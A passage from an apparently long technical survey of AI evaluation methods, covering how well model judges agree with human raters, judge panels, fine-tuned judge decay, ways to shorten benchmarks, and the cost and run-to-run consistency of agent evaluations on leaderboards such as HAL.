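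| Skywork-Critic 70B (fine-tuned) | 0.08 | 0.48 (0.03 to 0.80) | $0.74 |

If both answers win equally often and there are no ties, a kappa of 0.17 means that judge and voter agree on about 58.5% of comparisons. The cheapest judge tied for the highest kappa, although the most expensive cost 17 times as much. The rank correlations cover only 20 models, so their intervals are too wide to distinguish the judges.

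The judges' kappa of 0.17 is lower than the 0.2 that Lushtaku and colleagues got by labelling 200 French and English comparisons themselves, although they write that the judges did better. The two figures also come from different samples, and with 200 comparisons the 0.2 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.14. The comparison does suggest that evaluation researchers could not predict the votes much better than the judges could.

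Verdicts this noisy can still produce a usable ranking, because errors partly cancel over many comparisons. The library's default judge gives each answer a mark from 0 to 10 and converts the difference into a probability that the first answer wins. Marks of 10 and 9 give a probability of 57%, and marks of 10 and 1 give 94%. Using these probabilities in the ranking gave better ratings than counting each comparison as a win or loss, but the ratings were still off by 54 Elo points on average. A gap of 54 points means the stronger model wins 58% of the time, so an error of that size can easily reorder models that are close together.

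### Why agreement is high in one study and low in another

Part of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.17 comes from the difference in measures, since 85% agreement without ties is a kappa of about 0.70. Dropping ties also widens the gap by removing the comparisons that people find hardest.

The voters probably don't explain the low agreement in the newer test, even though they are anonymous and follow no instructions. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 3,000 votes from the same website and found 87% agreement excluding ties, slightly higher than its agreement with their graduate students. The biggest difference between the two tests is probably the range of models compared. The website's models then ranged from GPT-4 to the very weak Dolly-12B, while the 20 models in the newer test are all strong.

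When two answers are almost equally good, even an ideal judge will agree poorly with human voters. Suppose voters pick the better answer 60% of the time. A judge that always picks the better answer then agrees with them on 60% of comparisons, for a kappa of about 0.2. Two voters would agree with each other only 52% of the time, for a kappa of 0.04. A low kappa on such votes could therefore come from a very good judge or a mediocre one. To tell a judge's mistakes from noise in the votes, a team needs several careful raters per comparison.

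The other big difference is that Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges the correct answer, so the judges mostly had to check whether two statements matched. Nobody can supply a correct answer for a question of taste or for research that hasn't been done yet.

Research proposals can be very hard for models to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) had models choose between two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of tests, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean a model judges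 worse than chance. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra was not a usable judge of research proposals, even though it is far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023.

### Judges that are consistently wrong

Teams often check a new judge by running it twice on the same outputs, because this needs no human labels. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that this check can reveal little about a judge's reliability. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, graded 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people graded the same answers.

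| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human marks | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human marks | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average mark compared with people | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

Llama was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate. Subtracting 23 points from all of Llama's marks would correct its average but not its ranking of the answers. On mathematics, Llama's marks had almost no correlation with the human marks (0.03), while Qwen's had a correlation of 0.51.

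This is an extreme case. The judges are small, old models, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The human raters also agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97. That is unusual for free-form answers, and it may have happened because many of GPT-2's answers were so plainly bad that raters had little to disagree about. If so, the judges' failure is more striking, but the gap between consistency and accuracy would probably be smaller with better judges and more typical answers.

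A repeat test detects only random variation, and current judges have little of it. In Nguyen and Ghose's experiment, four leading models already had an average self-consistency of 0.97 out of 1 with an ordinary prompt. Judges disagreed with each other far more than with themselves.

### Checklists with a trained aggregator

Nguyen and Ghose tried to reduce that disagreement by breaking each judgement into smaller ones. Their judges answer 20 yes/no questions about a summary's coherence instead of rating it from 1 to 5. Similar lists cover consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The reasoning is that a narrow question leaves less room for interpretation, and that misreading one question out of 20 has little effect.

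The simplest way to get a mark from a checklist is to calculate the share of yes answers. On coherence, this was less accurate than the ordinary prompt. The share may be stable from one judge to the next, but 80% yes doesn't necessarily correspond to what people would call a 4. Some questions also matter more than others. The second part of the pipeline therefore uses human marks to learn how to turn a pattern of answers into a mark. It does this with gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision rules, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees were trained on half of the summaries in SummEval, a public dataset with human ratings, and tested on another 40%.

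The combined pipeline had the lowest error on all four qualities, and average agreement between judges rose from 0.84 to 0.96. Agreement is 1 minus the average distance between two judges' marks, with the marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale of 1 to 5, the average distance fell from 0.64 points to 0.16.

Much of this gain could come from the trees predicting marks close to the mean. They are trained to minimise squared error, so when the checklist answers reveal little about a summary, the safest prediction is close to the average human mark. Suppose a program only moved each judge's mark three quarters of the way towards a fixed value. The distances between judges would shrink to a quarter, from 0.16 to 0.04 on the rescaled marks, and agreement would rise from 0.84 to 0.96. If the program gave every summary the same mark, agreement would be perfect. In the first case,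 the judges would still disagree about which summaries were better just as often as before.

Nguyen and Ghose note that their measure doesn't correct for chance and advise reading it together with accuracy. But good accuracy wouldn't rule out shrinking as the explanation for the high agreement, because moderate shrinking also reduces squared error. High agreement with a judge that the trees hadn't seen in training doesn't rule it out either, since the effect of shrinking would carry over to any judge. They don't report how well a constant mark would have done, how widely the predictions were spread or how much agreement the checklists achieve without the trees.

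Shrinking marks toward the average can let poor summaries through a release gate. Suppose the average human mark is 4.3, the pass mark is 4, and each mark's distance from the average shrinks by three quarters. A summary that deserved a 3.2 then gets just over 4.0 and passes. A team that uses this method should compare its error with the error from giving every summary the same mark, and count how many of the summaries that human raters failed still pass.

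The checklist has other advantages that don't depend on this. Developers can see which questions lowered a mark, and the method for calculating how much each input contributed to a prediction is exact for decision trees. The explanations that ordinary model judges give for their marks tend to be plausible without reflecting how the judges reached those marks. The pipeline's 90% ranges contained the human mark close to 90% of the time. These results come from one dataset of summaries, and the pipeline needs many human marks for training.

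### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to ask several models and combine their verdicts. This helps less when the models make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label 3,000 short reasoning problems, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each problem already had labels from 100 people.

When each model was scored only on whether it matched the most common human label, the 32 judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes, depending on the task. The design effect for items that share a source also applies to judges that share mistakes. If 32 votes are worth two, then 32/(1 + 31ρ) = 2, so the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors is about 0.48. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.48, or about 2.1, independent votes.

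A second measure is how well the panel reproduces the disagreement among people. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, a unanimous panel may pick the majority label but doesn't show that people disagree. On this measure, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people on the three tasks. Adding more judges of the same kind would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. In a separate test on toxic comments, with a partly different panel, the figure was 1.5. A third measure, which reflects how varied the judges' errors are, gave higher values of 4.2 to 6.5 on the reasoning tasks. But varied errors don't guarantee a good average, so the first two measures are better guides for a team that wants accurate verdicts.

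Vaugrante and Hagendorff found panels more useful. Averaging three judges that used different models, with prompts and scales free to vary, brought the average mark 35% closer to the human one for toxicity and 37% closer for sentiment. If the judges' errors were independent and centred on zero, averaging three would bring it 42% closer, so these gains are close to the best possible. The two studies don't really conflict, because a panel can balance models that are too strict overall against others that are too lenient, but it can't correct mistakes that most models make on the same item.

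Adding a second judge gave most of the benefit, and judges beyond the third added little. Using different models helped more than using different prompts with one model. At the prices in the JudgeArena table, a panel of Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 would cost $1.16 per 1,000 verdicts, much less than the most expensive judge alone.

The most accurate models don't necessarily make the best panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. In all eight cases they tried, some replacement made the majority vote more accurate and the errors more varied. The replacements ranked only between 15th and 32nd of 32 in accuracy, but they made different mistakes from the other judges. The gain in accuracy was small, at 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for the panels with the most varied errors. On 1,000 problems, 0.1 points is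 one problem. Luck probably explains part of the gain, since they searched thousands of panels and measured the winners on the same problems they used to pick them.

### Open, closed and fine-tuned judges

Scores from a closed judge can be compared with new ones only while the provider keeps the judge available. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which was the default judge of m-Arena-Hard, a benchmark in 23 languages. After that, nobody can add a new model to the old results, because a different judge would grade it by a different standard. Evaluators will have to choose another judge and regrade every stored answer.

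A team can keep its judge from changing by saving a copy of an open model and running it itself. In the JudgeArena test, the open model Gemma 4 31B matched the best closed model that Lushtaku and colleagues tried in agreement with human raters, but they did not include the largest closed models. They also ran nearly all their judges, including open ones, through a hosted service, which can change a model without notice.

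Model judges may also be unreliable in some languages. Lushtaku and colleagues compared three open judges with human votes in every language that had at least 100 votes. For three languages, the interval around kappa included zero, so the judges' agreement with humans may have been no better than chance. The library excludes those languages by default. A team that evaluates a product in several languages needs a calibration set for each.

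Developers can also train a small model for judging, which is cheaper to run than a large general one. The weak result of Skywork-Critic in the JudgeArena test suggests that such judges may become less reliable over time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, where they trained three models as judges with three methods each. They used two sets of questions, one of competition mathematics and one covering 14 subjects, including law and philosophy. Each training example paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question, and the judge had to pick the right one. The results below are for mathematics.

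Judges trained on answers from four older, weaker models were less accurate on answers from five stronger ones in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from harder problems, since a problem that a strong model always solves can't supply a wrong answer. A better test keeps the strong models' answers fixed and changes only the judges' training data. In that test, judges trained on the strong models' answers were more accurate than those trained on the weak models' answers in all nine combinations, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. They could also replace the older judges with little loss, since their accuracy on the weak models' answers was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of the judges trained on those models.

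Teams can update an existing judge instead of training a new one. Singh and colleagues continued training three old judges on answers from stronger models, and the drop in accuracy between weak and strong answers shrank from 5.5 to 2.9 points for one judge, from 1.6 to 0.4 for another and from 3.2 to 0.8 for the third.

New questions caused larger losses than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions, by up to 10.2 points. The largest of the three models lost the most. A fine-tuned judge can therefore look much better than it is if its developers test it on its training questions, even when all the answers are new.

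## Experiments on shrinking a test without losing its ranking

A model judge makes each mark cheaper, but the tested models still have to attempt every item. A team can also save money by giving them fewer items. Researchers usually use recorded results to study how much a test can be shortened. They take a table of many models' results on every item of a full test and divide the models into two groups. They use the first group's results to choose a small set of items. Then they score and rank the second group using only its results on those items, and check how close the scores and ranks come to those on the full test.

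### Ways to choose the items

The simplest method is to draw items at random and average the marks. Stratified sampling, a common refinement, draws equal numbers from each subject.

A second method, from *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), selects representative items. It describes each item by which of the known models got it right. A clustering program groups items with similar patterns, and the short test keeps the item closest to the centre of each group. If a group contains 280 of 14,000 items, its representative counts for 2% of the score. This works only if new models also tend to fail the items in a group together.

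Polo and colleagues also use item response theory, the statistics behind exams such as the SAT. It gives the probability that model l passes item i as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(α_i θ_l − β_i)))

Ability θ and difficulty β work much as capability and ease did in the mixed model described earlier. The new parameter, α, controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. In the full version, θ and α are lists of numbers, so a language model can be strong in one skill and weak in another. The table shows two invented items with a single ability and α = 2.

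| Model's ability | Chance on item A (β = 0) | Chance on item B (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 88% |

Item A is nearly useless for comparing the two stronger models because both almost always pass it, while item B separates them well. The formula can also estimate a model's chance of passing items it never attempted. If a model's answers on the short test suggest an ability of 2, items A and B add 0.98 and 0.50 to its estimated number of passes on the full test.

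Adaptive testing uses the same formula to choose each item. The program starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, picks the item that would reveal most about a model at that level, and updates the estimate after each answer. When α is the same for all items, the best item is one the model has a 50% chance of passing. A model that passes item A would get a harder item next. The drawback is that models answer different items, so evaluators can't compare them item by item and have to trust the formula.

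Coarse-to-fine testing uses fewer test items on models whose exact rank matters little. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) roughly estimate each new model's rank from a few items, then use more items only for models that seem to belong near the top.

### Early results on tests of single answers

Perlitz and colleagues used the results of 37 models on HELM, which had about 65,000 items in 16 groups called scenarios. Their method used 100 to 200 times less compute than the full benchmark and ranked the models in nearly the same order.

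This was possible partly because even the full test didn't reliably rank neighbouring models, which often swapped places when the researchers drew a different random sample. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computation was enough to bring the error rate below 5%.

Dropping whole scenarios did much more harm than dropping items within them, because a different choice of 16 scenarios would probably have produced a different ranking. *SimBA* (2025) accurately predicted models' scores on most of HELM's datasets from a few representative ones. The two results are compatible, because *SimBA* predicted scores on datasets already in the collection, whereas Perlitz and colleagues asked what would have happened if HELM's makers had chosen others.

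*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's scores on entire benchmarks it hasn't been tested on. It hid half the known scores of each of 84 models and predicted them from the rest. The median model's typical error was 7.6% of the score, or about 5 points on a score of 70. Such predictions give a rough idea of how good a model is but can't rank models with close scores.

Polo and colleagues reduced MMLU from 14,000 items to 100 and estimated the scores of newly released models with an average error of 1.9 points. For a model that scores 70%, a random sample of 100 items would have an average error of about 3.7 points, and matching their error would take about 370 random items. Careful selection therefore cut the number of items needed by a factor of almost four. The rest of the 140-fold reduction was possible because MMLU has far more items than are needed for an average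 error of 2 points.

### Telling close models apart

Average errors and rank correlations don't show which comparisons a short test gets wrong. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore measures how far apart two models must score on the full test for the short test to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time.

With 10 items, the best selection method could order models only if their scores differed by at least 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or 6 points on BIG-Bench Hard. With 10 random items from MMLU, the scores had to differ by at least 20 points. With about 250 items, random sampling did roughly as well as the other methods, and all of them could order models 2 points apart.

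The figure of 250 fits the arithmetic for paired comparisons. If two models get different marks on 15% of items and their overall scores are 2 points apart, 250 random items rank them correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a much lower standard than the significance test described earlier, which needed about 1,300 items for a 3-point gap.

Developers often compare models of similar size, which tend to have similar scores. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of pairs were within 5 points on MMLU-Pro, and no 25-item test could order such pairs reliably. The best model was more than 5 points from two thirds of the others, while a model in the middle was that far from only a third. This explains why the top of a ranking can look stable on a very short test. A high rank correlation may come mostly from pairs with large score gaps, which are easy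 to order.

Some kinds of task need more items than others. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) examined two tasks in which models answer questions about marked points in images. For each task, it drew 1,000 random sets of 100 items from the same pool, and the models' ranking could change completely from one set to another.

### New models and random samples

Most uses of a benchmark involve a model better than the ones already on record. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks under two conditions. In the first, they split the models at random. In the second, they chose items and fitted predictions using the weaker half of the models, then tested on the top 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

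| Method | Items | New models similar to old | New models better than old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 50 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 50 | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Representative items, weighted | 50 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Item response theory combined with representative items | 50 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Prediction with correction | 50 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Random sample, plain average | 100 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

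The regression learns how the old models' results on the 50 items relate to their full scores. It works very well for similar models but fails badly for better ones, because their scores fall outside the range it learned from. A plain average doesn't use the old models, so it doesn't have this problem.

Prediction with correction was the only method that beat the plain average in both conditions. It works like prediction-powered inference, but uses predictions from the old models' marks instead of a judge's grades. For better models, it reduced the error by only about 13%.

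In Zhang and colleagues' averages, 50 items with regression had a smaller error than 100 random ones. These averages don't support their claim that a random sample twice as large beats every method, even for models similar to the old ones. For models better than the old ones, doubling the random sample was clearly the best option.

In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on 70 benchmarks. When trained on results from just five models, the item response method from *tinyBenchmarks* had an average error of 3.7 points on text benchmarks, compared with 3.5 for random sampling. The learned methods improved when trained on results from hundreds of models, but few new benchmarks have results from that many models.

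A random sample's main weakness is an occasional very bad draw. Language models tend to fail the same items, so a sample that is too easy for one is usually too easy for all, and testing more models doesn't average the error away. Ling and colleagues reduce this risk in four steps:

1. Draw a random pool with four times as many items as the short test will have.
2. Run five models on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random candidate tests from the pool, which needs no further runs.
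4. Keep the candidate on which the five models' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool.

On tests that kept 10% of the items, this reduced the average error from 3.2 to 2.7 points for text and from 5.5 to 4.8 for agents. It also helped when the five models were older than the tested ones. The gain matters more for scores than for ranks, because difficulty shared by all the tested models cancels out when evaluators compare them.

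### Why agent tests shrink less

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the reduction at 100 to 200 times for tests of single answers but only 2 to 3.5 times for agent tests. It identifies no general way to shorten tests in which every run trains a new model.

The figure for agents comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which studied eight benchmarks and kept only tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. In the simplest form of item response theory, the information a task gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks, shrinking them by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. On the eighth, SciCode, only four of 65 tasks fell in the range, and the method didn't work.

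Agent tests are easier to shorten than these ratios suggest, because precision depends mainly on how many items remain. The full agent tests had at most 307 tasks, and Ndzomga's short versions had between 15 and 95, fewer than the 100 items Polo and colleagues kept from MMLU.

In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of tasks that kept a rank correlation of at least 0.95 for agents left out of the selection. They needed about the same number of tasks for two tests of very different sizes: 50 of the 295 in OSWorld, which tests using a computer through its screen, and 52 of the 63 in its successor, OSWorld2.

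### Why ranks survive a new scaffold better than scores

A short agent test also has to work for scaffolds that nobody had tried when the evaluators chose its tasks. Ndzomga tested this by leaving out all agents that used one scaffold, choosing tasks from the other agents' results, and predicting the full scores of the agents left out. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation averaged 0.92. The predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% when one agent was left out at a time.

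Suppose the short test contains half the tasks, and earlier agents scored 5 points lower on the full test than on the short one. A new scaffold then raises every model's success rate by 15 points on the selected tasks and by 3 points on the rest. Full scores rise by 9 points, but subtracting 5 from the short score predicts a rise of 15, so every prediction for the new scaffold is 6 points too high. This error doesn't change the order of models that all use the new scaffold, but it could place one of them above a slightly better model that uses the old scaffold. The predicted ranking is therefore reliable only when the change affects all the compared agents alike.

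The rank correlations are high partly because the short test and the full test share the same recorded runs, so a lucky pass on a task in the short test raises both scores. If a group of agents were equally good and passed tasks purely by chance, their scores on a random half of the tasks would still have a correlation of about 0.71 with their full scores. Chance affects scores most on tasks of middling difficulty, which Ndzomga's filter selects, so the shared runs raise the correlation more for the filter than for a random sample.

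The filter's average rank correlation was 0.92 on Online Mind2Web, where most agents had one run per task, against 0.81 for random samples. Both methods reached 0.98 on Terminal-Bench, which averages five runs per task. Terminal-Bench also had the most agents, which may explain part of the difference. A fairer test would rerun the selected tasks and compare the new results with the old full scores.

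### Choosing one agent under a budget

A company that only wants to choose an agent doesn't need a complete ranking. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) simulated this choice with recorded results and costs. Their best method, successive halving, spends the same amount of money on each candidate, drops the half with the lowest accuracy, and repeats with the rest. It resembles coarse-to-fine testing, but narrows down the agents instead of the tasks.

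On 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, successive halving met the study's target at 6.5% of the cost of running all 34 candidates on every task. Mid-range filtering needed 12%, and randomly chosen tasks needed 14%. Successive halving was cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven benchmarks when the program was given the cost of each run in advance. Without that information, which a real company wouldn't have, it was cheapest on four.

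The target was fairly easy to meet. In 80% of choices, the method had to find an affordable agent whose accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best affordable one. If two agents differ on five tasks and the same one solves all five, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. Significance at the usual 5% level therefore requires at least six such tasks, so a 48-task test cannot show a significant gap smaller than 12.5 points. One agent trailed the leader by 14.6 points and still counted as a good choice.

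By a stricter measure, the method picked the single most accurate affordable agent 60.5% of the time with a quarter of the full budget. On average, its choices were 1.4 points less accurate than the best, which is good enough for many companies.

Selecting tasks by difficulty can also mislead a company about running costs. The hardest tasks cost 1.7 times as much per attempt as medium-difficulty ones, so an estimate based only on medium-difficulty tasks was 20% too low for the full workload. An estimate based on random tasks was less than 2% too low.

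### Recording more from each run

Evaluators can also get more information from each run. Many tests measure a quantity, such as a program's speed, but record only whether it passed a threshold. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) studies the information lost this way.

One of Dong and colleagues' examples is ALE-Bench, which has 40 programming contests with numerical scores. The official scores divide the ten best models into three groups that differ significantly. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human's score, all ten fell into one group, because five models passed 39 of the 40 contests. Partial credit for runs below that score didn't help, since nearly half of all runs were above it. Raising the threshold to the contest winner's score separated the newer models into two groups but gave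 89% of the older models a score of zero.

They propose a graded score for runs that pass a basic check of correctness:

score = log(J/J_base)/log(J_ref/J_base)

J is the measured quantity, J_base is its value for a baseline, and J_ref is its value for a strong reference solution. If the reference solution makes a program twice as fast, a model that also makes it twice as fast scores 1, and a model that makes it four times as fast scores 2. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 3 count as 3 so that one very high result can't dominate the average.

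Dong and colleagues also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models and recorded the quantities that the tests normally discard. Three of the models tied on passes. On one task that all three always passed, Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it 1.3 times as fast. The overall ranking improved less, with the graded score distinguishing four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass or fail. The extra pair was no longer distinguishable when the researchers compared only passing runs.

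Graded scores help most when nearly all the leading models pass. On MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering where pass/fail results still separated the best models well, the graded score distinguished fewer groups of models than pass/fail results did. Many tasks also have no quantity to grade. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and none of the 30 tasks that Dong and colleagues checked from SWE-bench Verified do. Where a quantity does exist, it has to be one that users care about. Speed, for example, matters little to someone who needs a program that is easy to maintain.

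### What a short test leaves out

A short test can rank models well and still miss rare failures. If a model fails badly on 1% of items, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Choosing representative items instead doesn't help, since an unusual item is unlikely to be at the centre of a large group.

Filtering by difficulty removes tasks that almost every agent passes, so the test can miss failures that a release check is supposed to catch. It also removes tasks that almost every agent fails, so the first agent to solve one gets no credit. This is a serious problem for safety tests, where a new ability may be the most important result.

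Shrinking a test also makes its results for subgroups less reliable. A 100-item version of MMLU has, on average, fewer than two questions for each of its 57 subjects, so a model could lose most of its knowledge of law without a visible change in its overall score. A team that needs results by subject, language or customer group has to include enough items for each one.

Ndzomga recommends running the full test at the start, at intervals afterwards, and whenever agents' abilities jump. After a jump, tasks that used to separate agents may become easy for all of them, as item A did for the two stronger models. The team then has to choose new tasks, which requires full results from several of the new agents.

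## What the records of working leaderboards show about cost and reliability

The experiments on shorter tests reuse existing results. For agents, one of the largest public records of results is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports its first 21,730 runs, by nine models on nine benchmarks that cover programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each on average. The team ran the tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours, and its software logged every model call with its price.

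### What an agent evaluation costs

Costs vary very widely around the average of $1.84. In April 2026, Hugging Face published an accounting by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation. The table shows part of it, and each figure is the cost of testing one agent once on the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data analyses | $0.19 to $77 |
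| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on live websites | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | 165 questions that need web searches and files | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to reproduce | about $9,500 |

Part of the cost range within a benchmark comes from token prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The rest comes from how many tokens the agent uses, which depends on the scaffold and on how long the model works before stopping.

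On PaperBench, an attempt at one paper costs about $400 in model use, and grading it with a model judge against a detailed rubric costs another $66. A cheaper version grades the code without running it. This halves the cost of the attempts and cuts grading to $10 per paper, but it no longer checks whether the program produces the paper's results. Testing can even cost more than training. To evaluate a new model design on The Well, a collection of scientific simulations, a team has to train it 80 times for 12 hours each.

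### Reporting cost beside accuracy

On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, or $13.14 per completed task. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold completed 42% for $171, or $1.35 per completed task. With 300 tasks, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is almost 8 points if results aren't paired by task, so these scores don't show which agent is more accurate. A ranking by accuracy alone would put the two agents in an order that may be due to chance and leave out a ninefold difference in cost.

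Kapoor and colleagues give this pair as an example of how much the scaffold matters, but the two agents also use different models. With the model o3, HAL's general-purpose scaffold answered 28.5% of the GAIA questions for $2,828. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the project's live site, lists the same scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.5% for $178. The model probably explains most of the difference.

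HAL plots cost against accuracy and marks the Pareto frontier, the agents that offer the best accuracy for their price. If one agent solves 30% of tasks for $10 and another solves 50% for $100, a user who sends half the tasks to each would solve about 40% for $55. An agent that solves 38% for $60 is below the frontier, because the mixture is cheaper and more accurate. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average the frontier included fewer than a third of the models.

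Longer reasoning was often a poor use of money too. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction in most runs, but the count includes ties. If the setting made no difference, chance would produce a similar result, so the comparison shows that the gain was unreliable but doesn't show that longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

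Costs in dollars go out of date quickly. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one benchmark with cost measured in dollars and for three with cost measured in tokens. A leaderboard that also publishes token counts lets readers recalculate the cost at current prices.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

HAL spent $40,000 on one run per task. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs per task would cost about $320,000, and that evaluating a single agent on PaperBench would cost more than $75,000 with the same change. Eight is a convention, and the number of runs a team needs depends on what it wants to know. If it wants an average score, the money is usually better spent on new tasks than on repeated runs, as earlier sections showed. But only repeated runs can show whether an agent that handles a customer's request once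 will handle the same request again.

On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent's success rate could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when a task counted only if all eight runs succeeded. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would pass all eight runs on just 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of them. The agent must therefore be more reliable on some tasks than on others. For example, it may always succeed on a quarter of them and have a 47% chance on each of the rest. In that case, a company could safely give the agent that quarter of requests if it could identify them in advance.

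A team that only wants this figure can save money by not rerunning a task once it has failed. In the example above, it would need about 3.4 runs per task on average instead of eight. It would still learn the ordinary success rate from the first run of each task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat repeatability as a property of the product. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. If an agent passes a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

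consistency = (2p − 1)²

and the overall figure is the average across tasks. Five passes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so the measure is useful only beside accuracy. It also has a floor, since an agent that passed every run by the toss of a coin would score 0.2 on average with five runs.

Consistency was modest for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction.

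Rabanser and colleagues present these measures as independent of accuracy, but consistency partly depends on it. An agent that passes 95% of its runs must have a consistency of at least 0.81, because so few failures limit how much its results can vary between runs. Their results come from one scaffold per benchmark, and 26 tasks is a very small sample. They leave safety out of the combined score because an average would hide rare, severe failures.

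How much consistency a product needs depends on whether someone checks its work. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can use an assistant that fails unpredictably one time in ten, but that failure rate is too high for a customer service agent that issues refunds without review.

### Ranking systems and ranking models

Repeated runs show how consistent one agent is, but a leaderboard's readers usually want to know whether the agents would rank in the same order on other tasks or with another scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies this with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. When several examiners mark students' answers to several questions, the theory estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from the students and how much from the questions, the examiners and their combinations. Here the models correspond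 to the students and the scaffolds to the examiners.

They used 29,923 runs from HAL, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Different reasoning settings of one model count as different models. Like the mixed model described earlier, theirs uses the log-odds scale. The variances below are the squares of their estimated standard deviations.

| Symbol | Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| M | Some models are better in general | 0.61 |
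| BM | A model suits a particular benchmark | 0.27 |
| MA | A model suits a particular scaffold | 0.13 |
| BMA | A model suits a scaffold on a particular benchmark | 0.30 |
| IM | A model suits a particular task | 0.77 |
| E | Everything else, including chance between runs | 3.29 |

Task difficulty cancels out, as in the paired comparisons described earlier. The value of E follows from the way the model turns log-odds into passes and failures, so it isn't an estimate.

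With b benchmarks, i tasks in each and a scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

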